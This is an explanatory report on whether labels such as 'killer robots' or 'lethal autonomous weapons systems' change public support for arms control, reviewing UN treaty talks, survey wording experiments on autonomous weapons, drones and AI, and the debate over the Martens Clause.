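# How the names given to military AI risks affect support for arms control

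## What are these weapons called, and what could a name change?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simple versions have existed for decades, and newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets. Since 2014, governments have met at the United Nations to discuss whether to ban or restrict these weapons. Campaigners call them "killer robots", diplomats call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and the Pentagon writes of "autonomy in weapon systems". A frightening name might win support for an arms control treaty, but it might also make the subject sound like science fiction or draw attention away from other military uses of AI.

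The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) counts 128 states as parties. Decisions require consensus, so one state can block them. At the review conference of November 2026, 98 states backed a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But opposition from the United States and Russia prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as reported in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

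### The names and their users

| Name | Typical users | What the name picks out |
|---|---|---|
| "Killer robots" | Campaigners, headline writers | An agent: a machine that kills |
| "Fully autonomous weapons" | Some campaigners, the AI company Anthropic | A weapon with no human involvement, to a degree that users rarely specify |
| "Lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) | Diplomats at the CCW | A class of weapon |
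| "Autonomy in weapon systems" | The Pentagon | A function that many weapons can have |

Writers often switch names within a text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) uses "killer robots" in its headline and "autonomous weapons systems" in its first sentence. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-profit groups, wrote of "autonomous weapons" when it announced the 98 supporting states. Journalists do something similar. Euronews' *Countries to decide future of ‘killer robots’ at UN conference* (2026) has the phrase in quotation marks in its headline. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report published by Geo News, uses the official term and notes that the weapons are "killer robots to their critics".

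Calling a weapon a killer attributes the act to the machine and leaves out the commander who sent it. People easily come to think of machines this way. *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, Millar and Moon's review of opinion surveys on military robots, describes an experiment in which the researcher Kate Darling asked people to crush a small bug-like robot with a mallet. Some had first heard a story about the robot, one version of which included a name and things it "likes to play". They hesitated significantly longer than people who had heard nothing. Since the story made people gentler toward the same robot, it would be rash to infer that an agent-like name for a weapon must raise support for a ban.

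"Fully autonomous weapons" sounds more sober but is hardly more exact. The Pentagon's own term, "autonomous weapon system", covers any weapon that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). That includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, which a listener could reasonably think "fully" excludes. The difference had consequences in 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in public over military use of the company's models. *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn for the Council on Foreign Relations, traces part of the quarrel to the gap between the two phrases. Horowitz had complained in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*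 that people who speak of fully autonomous weapons do everyone a disservice "because nobody knows what they mean". Horowitz and Kahn have both worked on such policy at the Pentagon and naturally prefer its vocabulary, but the complaint is fair.

LAWS is the official name at the CCW. It refers to a class of weapons that states could in principle list and prohibit, although for years they could not agree on what belonged to it. In September 2026 their expert group adopted a description by consensus. As Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), it covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator, resulting in loss of life. Diplomats call this a characterisation and have not yet accepted it as a definition.

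The Pentagon's 2012 directive, revised in 2023, is titled "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the directive's test as "functional, not physical", meaning that it depends on the part a human plays in targeting. On this view, there is no new type of weapon to ban. The Patriot missile system and the US Navy's close-in guns, both from the 1980s, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any person could. Few headline writers would call either one a killer robot. *What are LAWS?*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), also includes landmines among weapons with autonomous functions and adds that such weapons do not need AI.

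The functional wording can help military powers protect what they already own, but someone can think of autonomy as a function and still want to forbid some uses of it. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), for example, want new international law, yet they write in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* that autonomous weapons "are not a specific category of weapon", and they borrow a functional definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross.

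### What the weapons are not

Autonomous weapons appear in the same news stories as remotely piloted drones and decision-support systems, but they differ from both in who picks the target.

The Harpy is an Israeli flying munition that dates from the early 1990s. According to the think tank CEPA, it can circle over an area for up to nine hours in search of radar signals, and it attacks the radars it detects without human supervision. Before launch, a person sets the area and the range of radio frequencies, but nobody picks the particular radar. That makes the Harpy an autonomous weapon, even though its software cannot learn and its behaviour is fairly predictable.

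The Predator, a US drone, could also fly itself to a set of coordinates, but an operator, who might be in Nevada, made the final decision to release its missiles. It was therefore a remotely piloted weapon, even when it flew by itself.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and suggests targets or actions to a human who formally decides. The usual example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which US Central Command used in its 2026 campaign against Iran. According to Horowitz and Kahn, such software helps commanders identify possible targets before people decide whether to proceed and operators attack with weapons that may or may not be autonomous. They write of the software, "Those are not weapon systems." This is correct by definition, but the definition does not settle how meaningful the human decision is when the software produces targets quickly.

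Some weapons can be either semi-autonomous or autonomous in the Pentagon's terms, depending on the rules for using them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. They can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on whether to attack. That rule makes the Altius semi-autonomous. If a commander dropped the rule, the same drone would become an autonomous weapon without any change to its hardware.

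### A name alone, or a name with an argument

Suppose a pollster asks half of a sample, "Some countries are developing weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Would you support or oppose a treaty to ban these killer robots?" The other half gets the same two sentences, with "autonomous weapons" in place of "killer robots". Both halves have read the same description, so a difference in support larger than chance would explain is a label effect, meaning a change in answers caused by the name alone.

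Now suppose both halves of the sample read "autonomous weapons", but the pollster also tells one half that such weapons "might mistake civilians for soldiers". A gap in support here comes from an emphasis frame, a message that stresses one consideration. Such a message changes the information as well as the wording, because it gives one half a reason that the other half did not get.

People often call both label effects and emphasis effects "framing", but the two have different implications. A large label effect would suggest that opinion on the weapons is shallow, since people would be reacting to a sound or an image. A large emphasis effect is compatible with sensible opinions, because people ought to respond to reasons. Campaigners could use evidence of emphasis effects to choose their arguments, and evidence of label effects to choose a name for the weapons.

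People can answer a question based on its emphasis, without considering its subject. In an invented example, Millar and Moon ask whether a government should develop autonomous weapon systems "to guard against terrorism", then replace the weapons with "phased cyclotrons". Respondents who don't know what a phased cyclotron is can still answer based on their views on terrorism. As the stated purpose becomes more specific, answers can depend less on the weapon.

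Researchers isolate the effect of a name with a wording experiment, in which a computer randomly assigns respondents to different versions of one question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, knowledge of the subject and other traits, so the name is the only systematic difference between them. Comparing two separate polls cannot isolate this effect, because if one organisation asks about "killer robots" and another asks about LAWS, the polls will also differ in their dates, samples, earlier questions and answer options.

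The sample size limits what such an experiment can detect. With 1,000 people in each group and support near 50 per cent, the standard error of the gap between the groups is √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points. Even if the name has no effect, chance will produce gaps of up to about 4.4 points in 19 surveys out of 20. A survey of this size would usually miss a two-point effect, so a finding of "no difference" means only that there is no large difference.

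Changing only the name in a survey question is difficult. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter put two questions about these weapons, with randomly varied wording, into a US survey. One of them, which Millar and Moon reprint, asked about support for either "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" or "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". Both versions stated the same goal, a global treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to take a life. The name is almost the only difference, but the second version also replaces "ban" with "stop" and a general description with the title of a real organisation, which some respondents may have heard of.

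Whether the question describes the weapon also matters. A respondent who sees only "killer robots" may imagine a different object from the one the pollster has in mind, which Millar and Moon call "Terminator Bias", after the film. Opposition may then come from dislike of the name or dislike of a machine that nobody is building. Researchers who want to know whether the name alone has an effect should therefore include a description, but those studying how headlines affect readers have some reason to leave it out, because most headlines carry no definition.

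### Four routes from a name to a policy

Experiments of this kind concern public opinion, which is only one of the ways a name could affect arms control. Opinion matters particularly in this field because of the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war. The clause protects people in situations that existing treaties don't cover, by appeal to humanity and to "the dictates of the public conscience". Lawyers disagree about how to apply it, but it gives both sides of the arms control debate a reason to cite polls. A poll is weak evidence of conscience if changing the weapon's name would reverse the result. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes a more ordinary political mechanism, in which a permissive public leaves governments free to adopt military AI, while civil-society groups can mobilise a worried public to restrain them.

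A name can also attract news coverage, which could matter even if no reader changes their mind, since ministers are more likely to spend time on a subject that is in the news. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya. Bode and colleagues note that the incident was hard to verify, and that the manufacturer's chief executive insisted that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes a button. Media around the world nevertheless presented it as the first use of autonomous weapons in battle, often using the words "killer robots". The phrase may have helped the story spread, but the first use of any new weapon is news, so this episode alone cannot show whether the phrase made a difference.

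A name could affect arms control without changing public opinion, by changing what a treaty covers. Negotiators have to define what they are restricting, and the term they start from can narrow or widen that definition. Bode and colleagues point out that both "killer robots" and LAWS stress killing. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon does not require it to be lethal. The Harpy is plainly an autonomous weapon under that definition, but whether it is a *lethal* one could depend on whether anybody is standing near the radar it attacks. A narrow definition also lets a government support a ban while giving up little. Bode and colleagues report that China has given qualified backing to a legal ban while defining the weapons narrowly. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) attributes much of the stalemate to the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control".

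A name can also influence what stays off the agenda. Jungherr and colleagues argue that most public and academic debate about military AI has concentrated on lethal autonomous weapons, which they call "only an edge case" among uses that include logistics, surveillance, cyber operations and advice for commanders. If attention is scarce, a vivid name for one risk may draw attention away from the others. Critics usually blame "killer robots" for this, but every name in use refers to a weapon or a function of one, and Maven is neither. Replacing "killer robots" with LAWS would not obviously bring Maven into the debate. The characterisation of September 2026 might do so in part, because on Sari's reading, software that processes sensor data for an autonomous weapon could count as a component of the weapon system. That would be an effect of the drafting, whatever name was used. Escalation, in which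 a conflict becomes wider or more violent by intent or by accident, fits the names even less well, because it depends on how opposing forces react to each other and can happen even when humans control every weapon.

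## Does saying "killer robots" make people more likely to support a ban?

Nearly all the direct evidence comes from one survey of 1,000 Americans, in which people who read about "killer robots" answered much like people who read a less dramatic name. The survey was large enough to rule out a big effect but could easily have missed a modest one. Experiments on names for drones and for AI software give some idea of what it might have missed.

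### The 2013 survey

Before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in April 2013, Gregory McNeal wrote in Forbes that Human Rights Watch was relying on "scare tactics" to simplify a complex subject. Charli Carpenter replied on the international-affairs blog Duck of Minerva that this charge makes sense only if people fear the weapons more when they are called "killer robots". She had just tested that in the wording experiment discussed in the previous section.

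YouGov ran the survey for Carpenter on 10–12 May 2013, with a sample of Americans that it matched on age, race, income, party, military status and other traits. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) gives the full wording. Two questions came in two versions, each seen by about 500 people. The question about the weapons first explained that humans pilot drones remotely, but that several nations were developing "robotic weapons" that could choose targets and fire "without a human in the loop". It then asked how people felt about the trend toward using completely autonomous "robotic weapons" in war, with "lethal robots" as the final term in the other version. The question about the campaign used "Killer Robots" in one version and "fully autonomous weapons" in the other.

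Across both versions, 55 per cent opposed the weapons (39 per cent strongly), 26 per cent were in favour and 18 per cent were unsure. Fifty-three per cent supported the ban campaign, 19 per cent opposed it and 28 per cent were unsure. Carpenter found that the wording had "almost no effect" on either question, and the small differences fell within the survey's margin of error. In *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), she told her university's press office that people were "not simply scared of the label" but scared of taking humans out of the decision.

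The question about the weapons is a weaker test than the press release suggests, because neither version contained the words "killer robots". Both phrases it compared include a form of "robot", everyone had just read "robotic weapons" in the introduction, and "lethal" is milder than "killer", so a large gap would have been surprising.

The question about the campaign offered a sharper contrast, but it came second. By then everyone had read a description of the weapons and given an opinion on them, so the name had less room to influence their answers. Someone who sees "killer robots" in a headline has no such description and may well picture the Terminator, as Millar and Moon warned. Carpenter's result therefore applies best to people who already know roughly what the weapons are.

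The reasons people gave fit her interpretation. In openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*, Carpenter described a preliminary sorting of about 500 written explanations. The most common reason among opponents was that machines cannot match human judgement of a situation. Others mentioned accountability, empathy and the chance of error. A significant number called the idea frightening or repulsive, and one undecided respondent wrote of "the terminator in real life". People do not always know what has swayed them, so their explanations cannot rule out an effect of the name, but most of the worries would apply equally to a weapon with a neutral name.

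Carpenter also noted that 73 per cent of active-duty military personnel disapproved of the weapons, more than in any other group. That figure deserves little weight, because a representative sample of 1,000 American adults would contain fewer than ten people on active duty. Opposition among veterans (63 per cent) and military families (62 per cent) was measured in larger groups, and was above the national figure, though not far above it. These results are some evidence against the idea that opposition comes from people who have only seen such weapons in films.

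Later polls found similar majorities without using the phrase in their questions. In December 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 61 per cent opposed their use and 22 per cent supported it. A YouGov poll of ten EU countries in October 2019 used the same term and found that 73 per cent wanted their government to work towards an international ban, according to a presentation by the campaign's Marta Kosmyna in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). The campaign commissioned both polls. Neither poll can measure the effect of the label, but they show that a majority against the weapons does not depend on the words "killer robots".

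### How large an effect could Carpenter have missed?

With 500 people in each group and opposition near 55 per cent, the standard error of the gap between the groups is

√(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 500) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of about 6 points. If the observed gap was close to zero, the data are compatible with the name having any effect from a 6-point drop in opposition to a 6-point rise.

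The margin shows what the survey could rule out afterwards. Researchers planning an experiment usually use a stricter standard, an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that exists. That requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or 9 points here.

Even these figures are slightly optimistic, because they assume a simple random sample. The margin of error for such a sample of 1,000 would be 3.1 points, but YouGov gave 3.6. Pollsters usually weight some respondents more heavily than others to make a sample resemble the population, and this makes the results less precise. If the comparison between the versions loses precision to the same degree, the margin of error on the gap grows to about 7 points, and the smallest effect the poll could reliably detect grows to about 10. The poll would then miss a real effect of 5 points about seven times in ten.

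An effect of 5 points would be useful to a campaign. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting even a 3-point effect, a researcher would need about 4,300 people per version, before allowing for weighting. Carpenter could not realistically have surveyed that many people with two questions on a shared commercial survey.

The survey is more informative about whether the name could have created the majority against these weapons. If the vivid wording added 7 points, the most that the margin of error comfortably allows, the overall figure of 55 per cent would be an average of about 58.5 per cent among people who read about "lethal robots" and 51.5 per cent among people who read about "robotic weapons". Most people would still have opposed the weapons under the drier name. Similarly, support for the campaign could have fallen to 49.5 per cent without the words "killer robots", still far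 above the 19 per cent or so who opposed it. McNeal's charge therefore does not explain why Americans disliked these weapons, although the phrase may have added a few points. For lawyers who cite polls as evidence of the public conscience, whether the majority survives a change of name matters more than whether the effect is exactly zero.

### Science-fiction fans

The term "killer robots" may remind people of frightening films, if it does frighten them. Analysts often assume that science fiction influences public views of technology, as in *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (2018), from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS. Kevin Young and Carpenter tested this assumption in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), which they summarised for the political science site Good Authority.

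They gave 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and television series, several of which feature killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions on autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. The first half therefore had fictional robots fresh in their minds when they gave their views. Psychologists call this technique priming. The experiment also varied the name of the weapons.

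Neither the name nor the priming had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons. Priming them with the questions about films increased their opposition further, but only among the most devoted viewers.

The article probably only reanalyses the 2013 survey. Both publications have the same sample size and label test, and both discuss respondents' written explanations. In 2013 Carpenter described her survey as part of a project on popular culture and security norms, and the later article's summary refers to "an earlier exploratory analysis" with the same result. If the article does reuse the 2013 data, the two publications report a single test of the name, and their agreement does not make the finding more certain.

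The result for devoted viewers is interesting but uncertain. Nobody assigned people to watch *The Terminator*, so fans may differ from other people in other ways, such as how closely they follow technology. The order of the questions was random, which makes the priming result better evidence of cause and effect, but it rests on a small number of people. If the keenest fifth of the sample counted as devoted viewers, for instance, each group would have had about 100 people, and chance alone could produce a gap of up to 14 points. Looking for effects in several subgroups also makes it more likely that researchers will find one by chance.

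Young and Carpenter concluded that the weapons themselves cause more of the fear than the campaigners' language does. They noted that only a few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views. The results suggest that if film imagery strengthens opposition at all, it does so in a minority who know the films well. However, Young and Carpenter primed people by asking about films, and a passing mention of "killer robots" is a much weaker reminder.

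### Names for drones

In a similar dispute over words, some drone companies tried to persuade American journalists to stop writing "drone", because they feared it would make people think of military strikes. PytlikZillig, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *A Drone by Any Other Name*, tested whether the word did any harm. In 2014 and 2015, they recruited 877 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read a short definition and a scenario about a possible civilian use, with the aircraft called a "drone", an "aerial robot", an "unmanned aerial vehicle" or an "unmanned aerial system". The researchers also randomly varied who would use the aircraft, for what purpose, and how much it would fly itself.

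On a seven-point scale of support, average scores for the other three names ranged from 0.18 points below "drone" to 0.09 above it, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The aircraft's purpose mattered far more, with support 1.36 points lower when it would look for illegal activity than when it would monitor or discover natural resources. An earlier Australian study, which the researchers cite, also found that the name had little or no effect on attitudes to drones.

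The team repeated the experiment until 2019, by which time more than 7,000 people had taken part, many of them in nationally representative samples. The larger sample revealed a small effect of the name. In *Public Opinions of Unmanned Aerial Technologies in 2014 to 2019*, PytlikZillig, Walther and colleagues (2019) estimated that the name accounted for 0.2 per cent of the variation in support, or a gap of at most about a fifth of a point between the best and worst names. "Drone" had the most support and the two technical names had the least, so the industry had been wrong about which word would hurt it. Carpenter, with 1,000 people, could have missed a similarly small effect, possibly in an unexpected direction.

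The name had a much larger effect on what people worried about. In 2016, a representative sample of about 2,100 Americans wrote down their concerns about the technology, and the researchers sorted the answers.

| Share of people who mentioned | "Drone" | "Unmanned aerial vehicle" | "Unmanned aerial system" | "Aerial robot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 52% | 24% | 28% | 30% |
| Misuse | 31% | 18% | 25% | 17% |
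| Reliability | 11% | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| Autonomy or piloting | 6% | 13% | 13% | 10% |

People who read "drone" were about twice as likely to mention privacy, and less than half as likely to mention reliability, as people who read one of the technical names. Yet average support hardly differed. One explanation is that "drone" was the only name that almost everyone knew. In the 2014 and 2015 surveys, 92 per cent of respondents had heard of drones, but only 33 per cent had heard of aerial robots. People probably associate a familiar word with stories in the news.

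Something similar could be true of autonomous weapons. "Killer robots" might make people think of machines that turn on their makers, and "autonomous weapons" of software that mistakes a bus for a tank, even if support for a ban is equal under both names. People who heard different names might then want different things from a treaty. For example, strict testing could satisfy people worried about faulty software but would do little for people who think that no machine should decide to kill. Someone could compare Carpenter's written explanations by version to see whether the name changes people's reasons.

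The drone experiments are an imperfect guide to opinion about weapons. They concerned peaceful uses, and none of the four names implies wrongdoing as "killer" does. In the 2018 paper, even the degree of autonomy had no effect on support, which would be surprising for machines that fire missiles.

### "Algorithm", "robot" and "AI"

In other experiments, changing only the name did alter people's judgements. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) collected ten names that researchers had used for software that makes or supports decisions, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "decision support system" and "robot". They gave each of 397 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, one of these names and no information about what the system did. The participants judged how complex, controllable or humanlike the system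 seemed, and whether it could do tasks such as diagnosing illness better than a person.

A follow-up study with 622 people used stories in which either a human manager or a system with one of six names made a decision about a worker. In one story, the decision was to assign a factory worker called Chris to check a piece of machinery, and in another it was a judgement of his performance based on recordings of customer calls. Only the decision-maker changed between versions of each story. Across the two studies, the choice of name affected how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them.

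Langer and colleagues argue that people rely on a name when they have little other information. This would help explain why the name mattered more in their studies than in Carpenter's. Her respondents knew from the introduction that the weapons would choose targets and fire without a human, which is the main thing anyone needs to know to object. The people who read about Chris knew what the software decided but very little about how it worked, so they could picture quite different machines depending on whether they read "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model".

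With ten names and 397 people, each name had only about 40 raters, and the researchers compared the names on many measures. They registered their plans in advance, which limits the scope for picking out favourable results, but some of the differences between names could still be due to chance. Trust in office software is also very different from support for a treaty. Someone may trust a "robot" less than an "algorithm" to grade employees and still have the same opinion of laws on either.

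The closest thing to a test of Terminator imagery is an experiment on AI in general. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read the same definition of AI. Some people also read that AI could "solve many of the world's problems", some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both messages, and some read neither. The researchers also randomly showed them pictures of virtual assistants, friendly-looking household robots or menacing film machines (a Terminator and the Marvel villain Ultron), or no pictures. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 by combining answers about developing it, funding research on it and banning it altogether.

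The frightening pictures had no significant effect by themselves. The messages made a small difference. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful message and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one, but neither group differed significantly from people who read no message.

Combinations of words and pictures mattered somewhat more. Support was lowest (2.22) when the frightening message came with the film villains, and highest (2.70) when the hopeful message came with Siri and Alexa. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people unsure what to make of a picture can use a matching message to interpret it. The gap of about half a point probably overstates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each. Even if the messages and pictures had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap of nearly 0.3 between the highest and lowest groups.

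Campaigners rarely use "killer robots" without an argument. If the phrase works like a picture of the Terminator, it might have little effect on its own but strengthen an accompanying warning. Carpenter's survey could not have detected this because neither of her questions included a warning. An experiment would have to vary both the name and the argument to test whether the argument persuades more people when it mentions killer robots.

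### Does the name make the subject sound silly?

Some people who want restrictions worry instead that the phrase hurts their case. In the comments below Carpenter's 2013 post, a reader objected that "killer robots" was "comic-book like language" for a serious subject, and that opponents of a ban could use the association with films to belittle the issue. Carpenter replied that she had tested for an effect in either direction and found little sign of one.

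Her data do suggest that the name does not greatly reduce support. The margin of 6 or 7 points applies in both directions, so if the name puts people off, it does not put off many. On the question about the campaign, the 500 people who read the arguably sillier title were about as likely to support the campaign as the other 500.

However, an average can hide effects that cancel out. If the phrase frightened one respondent in ten into opposing the weapons and made another one in ten stop taking the subject seriously, the totals would barely change. Young and Carpenter's fragile result for devoted science-fiction viewers gives some reason to think that people react differently to the same imagery. Comparing the full range of answers under each name could help, since a phrase that divides people should produce more strong opinions at both ends of the scale.

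People can also oppose killer robots without thinking them urgent, if they regard them as a problem for the next century. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, distinguish between what people can imagine and what they think is likely. The young adults they interviewed could vividly imagine and easily describe dystopian futures with AI and robots, often in terms borrowed from science fiction. A name that evokes such scenes could make the weapons easier to picture without convincing anyone that they are coming or that simpler versions already exist. Carpenter asked people only whether they approved, so testing this would require a survey that asks how likely they think the weapons are, or how high a ban should rank among a government's priorities.

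The reader also worried about how opponents of a ban would use the name, and a survey of the general public provides little evidence of what happens in a ministry. Campaigners had told Carpenter that the phrase was always meant more for journalists than for swaying opinion.

### Newer surveys and other languages

There appear to be no tests from 2024 to 2026 of how labels for autonomous weapons affect support for a ban, and none from any year that were done outside the United States or in a language other than English. This gap is serious because UN talks involve governments from all over the world and the phrase "killer robots" changes in translation. The usual Spanish version, "robots asesinos", is closer to "murderous robots", and nobody seems to have checked whether it affects Spanish speakers more than "killer robots" affects Americans.

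The American result also dates from May 2013, when the campaign was a month old and most respondents had probably never thought about the subject. They have since seen years of news about drones in Ukraine and about AI in general. PytlikZillig and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who have thought harder about an issue are less influenced by framing, in which case the name may matter even less today. But "killer robots" may have gained new associations from 13 years of headlines, just as "drone" seems to have become linked with privacy.

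Recent experiments on military AI vary the facts presented to people instead of the name used for the weapons. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments in the United States that varied how much the machine does without a human. *AI on the Battlefield?*, based on a survey of 2,500 Americans, examines whether external threats make people support the weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and the type of enemy in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. This four-country survey would have been a particularly good place to test the name too, since that would have required randomizing only one more piece of wording in each language.

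## What does change public support for autonomous weapons?

Facts about what an autonomous weapon would do can change people's survey answers by tens of percentage points. In one American experiment, only 7 per cent of people chose an autonomous drone over a remote-controlled one when they knew nothing about its accuracy. About 60 per cent chose it when they read that it was less likely to hit civilians. Other facts, such as whether officers would be held responsible for mistakes, made no clear difference.

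### Protecting troops and matching rivals

In 2013, Carpenter asked Americans how they felt about autonomous weapons without mentioning any particular war. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz tested whether the opposition she found would persist once people heard the arguments that governments are likely to make. He repeated a version of her question, but told some randomly chosen respondents that the weapons would protect American troops and others that foreign rivals were developing them. He also varied whether the weapons were described as more effective than the alternatives.

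Among people who received no context, 48 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 38 per cent supported them. Support was higher among those who read that the weapons would save troops or that rivals were working on them. Horowitz used a convenience sample of people who were easy to recruit, so his percentages are a poor guide to national opinion. The comparison between groups is more reliable because he randomly assigned what each person read.

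Gallup's polling suggests that foreign competition can increase public support for autonomous weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 48 per cent opposed American development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 per cent supported it. When Gallup asked people to imagine that other nations had developed the weapons first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. Strong support roughly doubled, from 12 to 25 per cent. The same people apparently answered both questions, which may exaggerate the shift, because adding a condition in a second question encourages people to reconsider. Vigers and Lall also describe the question as being about "other nations", although the Axios headline names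 China.

According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said in a talk that moral qualms go away when adversaries are already developing and deploying autonomous weapons. Gallup's figures suggest this is too strong, since almost a third of Americans remained opposed.

A person who supports matching a rival's weapons may also support a treaty. They may want no country to have autonomous weapons, yet refuse to let the United States be the only power without them. A ban that bound every country would suit them if they trusted the others to comply. Gallup asked only about American development, so it did not measure how many of the people who changed their answer think this way.

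### The dispute over the public conscience

Horowitz's result matters in law because the Martens Clause appeals to the public conscience. The Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed the clause at the 1899 Hague peace conference, and governments included an updated version in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Human Rights Watch invoked the clause against autonomous weapons in 2012. If that argument succeeded, the weapons could be unlawful even for countries that refuse to sign a ban.

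Some lawyers think the Martens Clause only reminds governments that customary law still applies where no treaty does, in which case no poll could make a weapon illegal. Others use it as a guide to interpreting existing rules, and some treat public conscience as a source of law in its own right. Even on that last reading, the clause does not specify whose conscience counts or how to measure it, so surveys of Americans could at best be a small part of the evidence.

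Horowitz concluded that it was "too early" to argue that public opposition puts autonomous weapons in breach of the clause, because the opposition depended on context. Carpenter countered that conscience concerns what people think is right, and that Horowitz had asked them to consider only short-term military need. She compared his scenarios to asking about torture when a bomb is about to go off. In a comment below his reply on Duck of Minerva, she told him that he was "asking people to turn their consciences off" while they answered. She also objected that his scenarios included the weapons' possible benefits but none of their dangers, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions.

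Horowitz replied that he had tested whether context changes opinion, a standard use of survey experiments, and had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He argued that most people know little about foreign policy and form their views while politicians and campaigners argue, so a question without context captures only a first reaction. He had left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already found that people opposed the weapons, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was. He also pointed out that people who dislike all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, so her question can't show whether they object to autonomy itself.

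In a longer version of the reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz doubted that moral and practical reasons separate as neatly as Carpenter's argument requires. The Martens Clause does not limit conscience to principles that ignore consequences. One person may see protecting civilians as a moral duty, while another sees it as a way to keep a war legitimate.

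Carpenter tried to separate people's reasons by reading their written explanations. She reported for Good Authority that most supporters of the weapons hoped to save American lives, and few mentioned foreign civilians. Almost nobody thought the weapons might reduce war crimes, although some experts make that argument. Carpenter classed the hope of saving American lives as self-interest, but it could also be a matter of conscience, since most people think a government has a moral duty not to waste its soldiers' lives.

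The change in answers doesn't establish that opinion was "still malleable", as Horowitz concluded, because a firm opinion can depend on circumstances. Most people firmly oppose killing, for example, but accept it in self-defence. Better evidence of malleability would be answers that changed when the facts stayed the same, for instance when only the label changed. Carpenter did not find a large label effect, which somewhat supports her view that the opposition is real.

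### Accidents, accountability and dignity

Because some people dislike all weapons, later researchers made respondents choose between two. For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed 999 Americans in June 2022 through the paid research platform Prolific. Everyone read about a UN-backed force fighting the militant group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force's commander had found a suspected training camp near a village and could attack with either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. A human pilot would choose the remote-controlled drone's target, while a computer program would choose the autonomous drone's target "without further human input". Either drone might kill civilians by mistake.

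The researchers randomly varied what people read about that risk. One group received no further information. Three other groups read that data from previous operations showed either an equal risk for both drones, a modestly higher risk for the remote-controlled drone, or a much higher risk for it. A fifth group read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians.

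The article reports most results as odds ratios. Odds are the share of people who choose an option divided by the share who do not, so 7 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. Learning that the risks were equal multiplied the odds of choosing the autonomous drone by 2.0, to about 0.15, or 13 per cent. The other percentages in the table come from the same calculation.

| What people read about the risk to civilians | Odds ratio compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
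|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the remote-controlled drone | 10.2 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 1.2 | about 66% |

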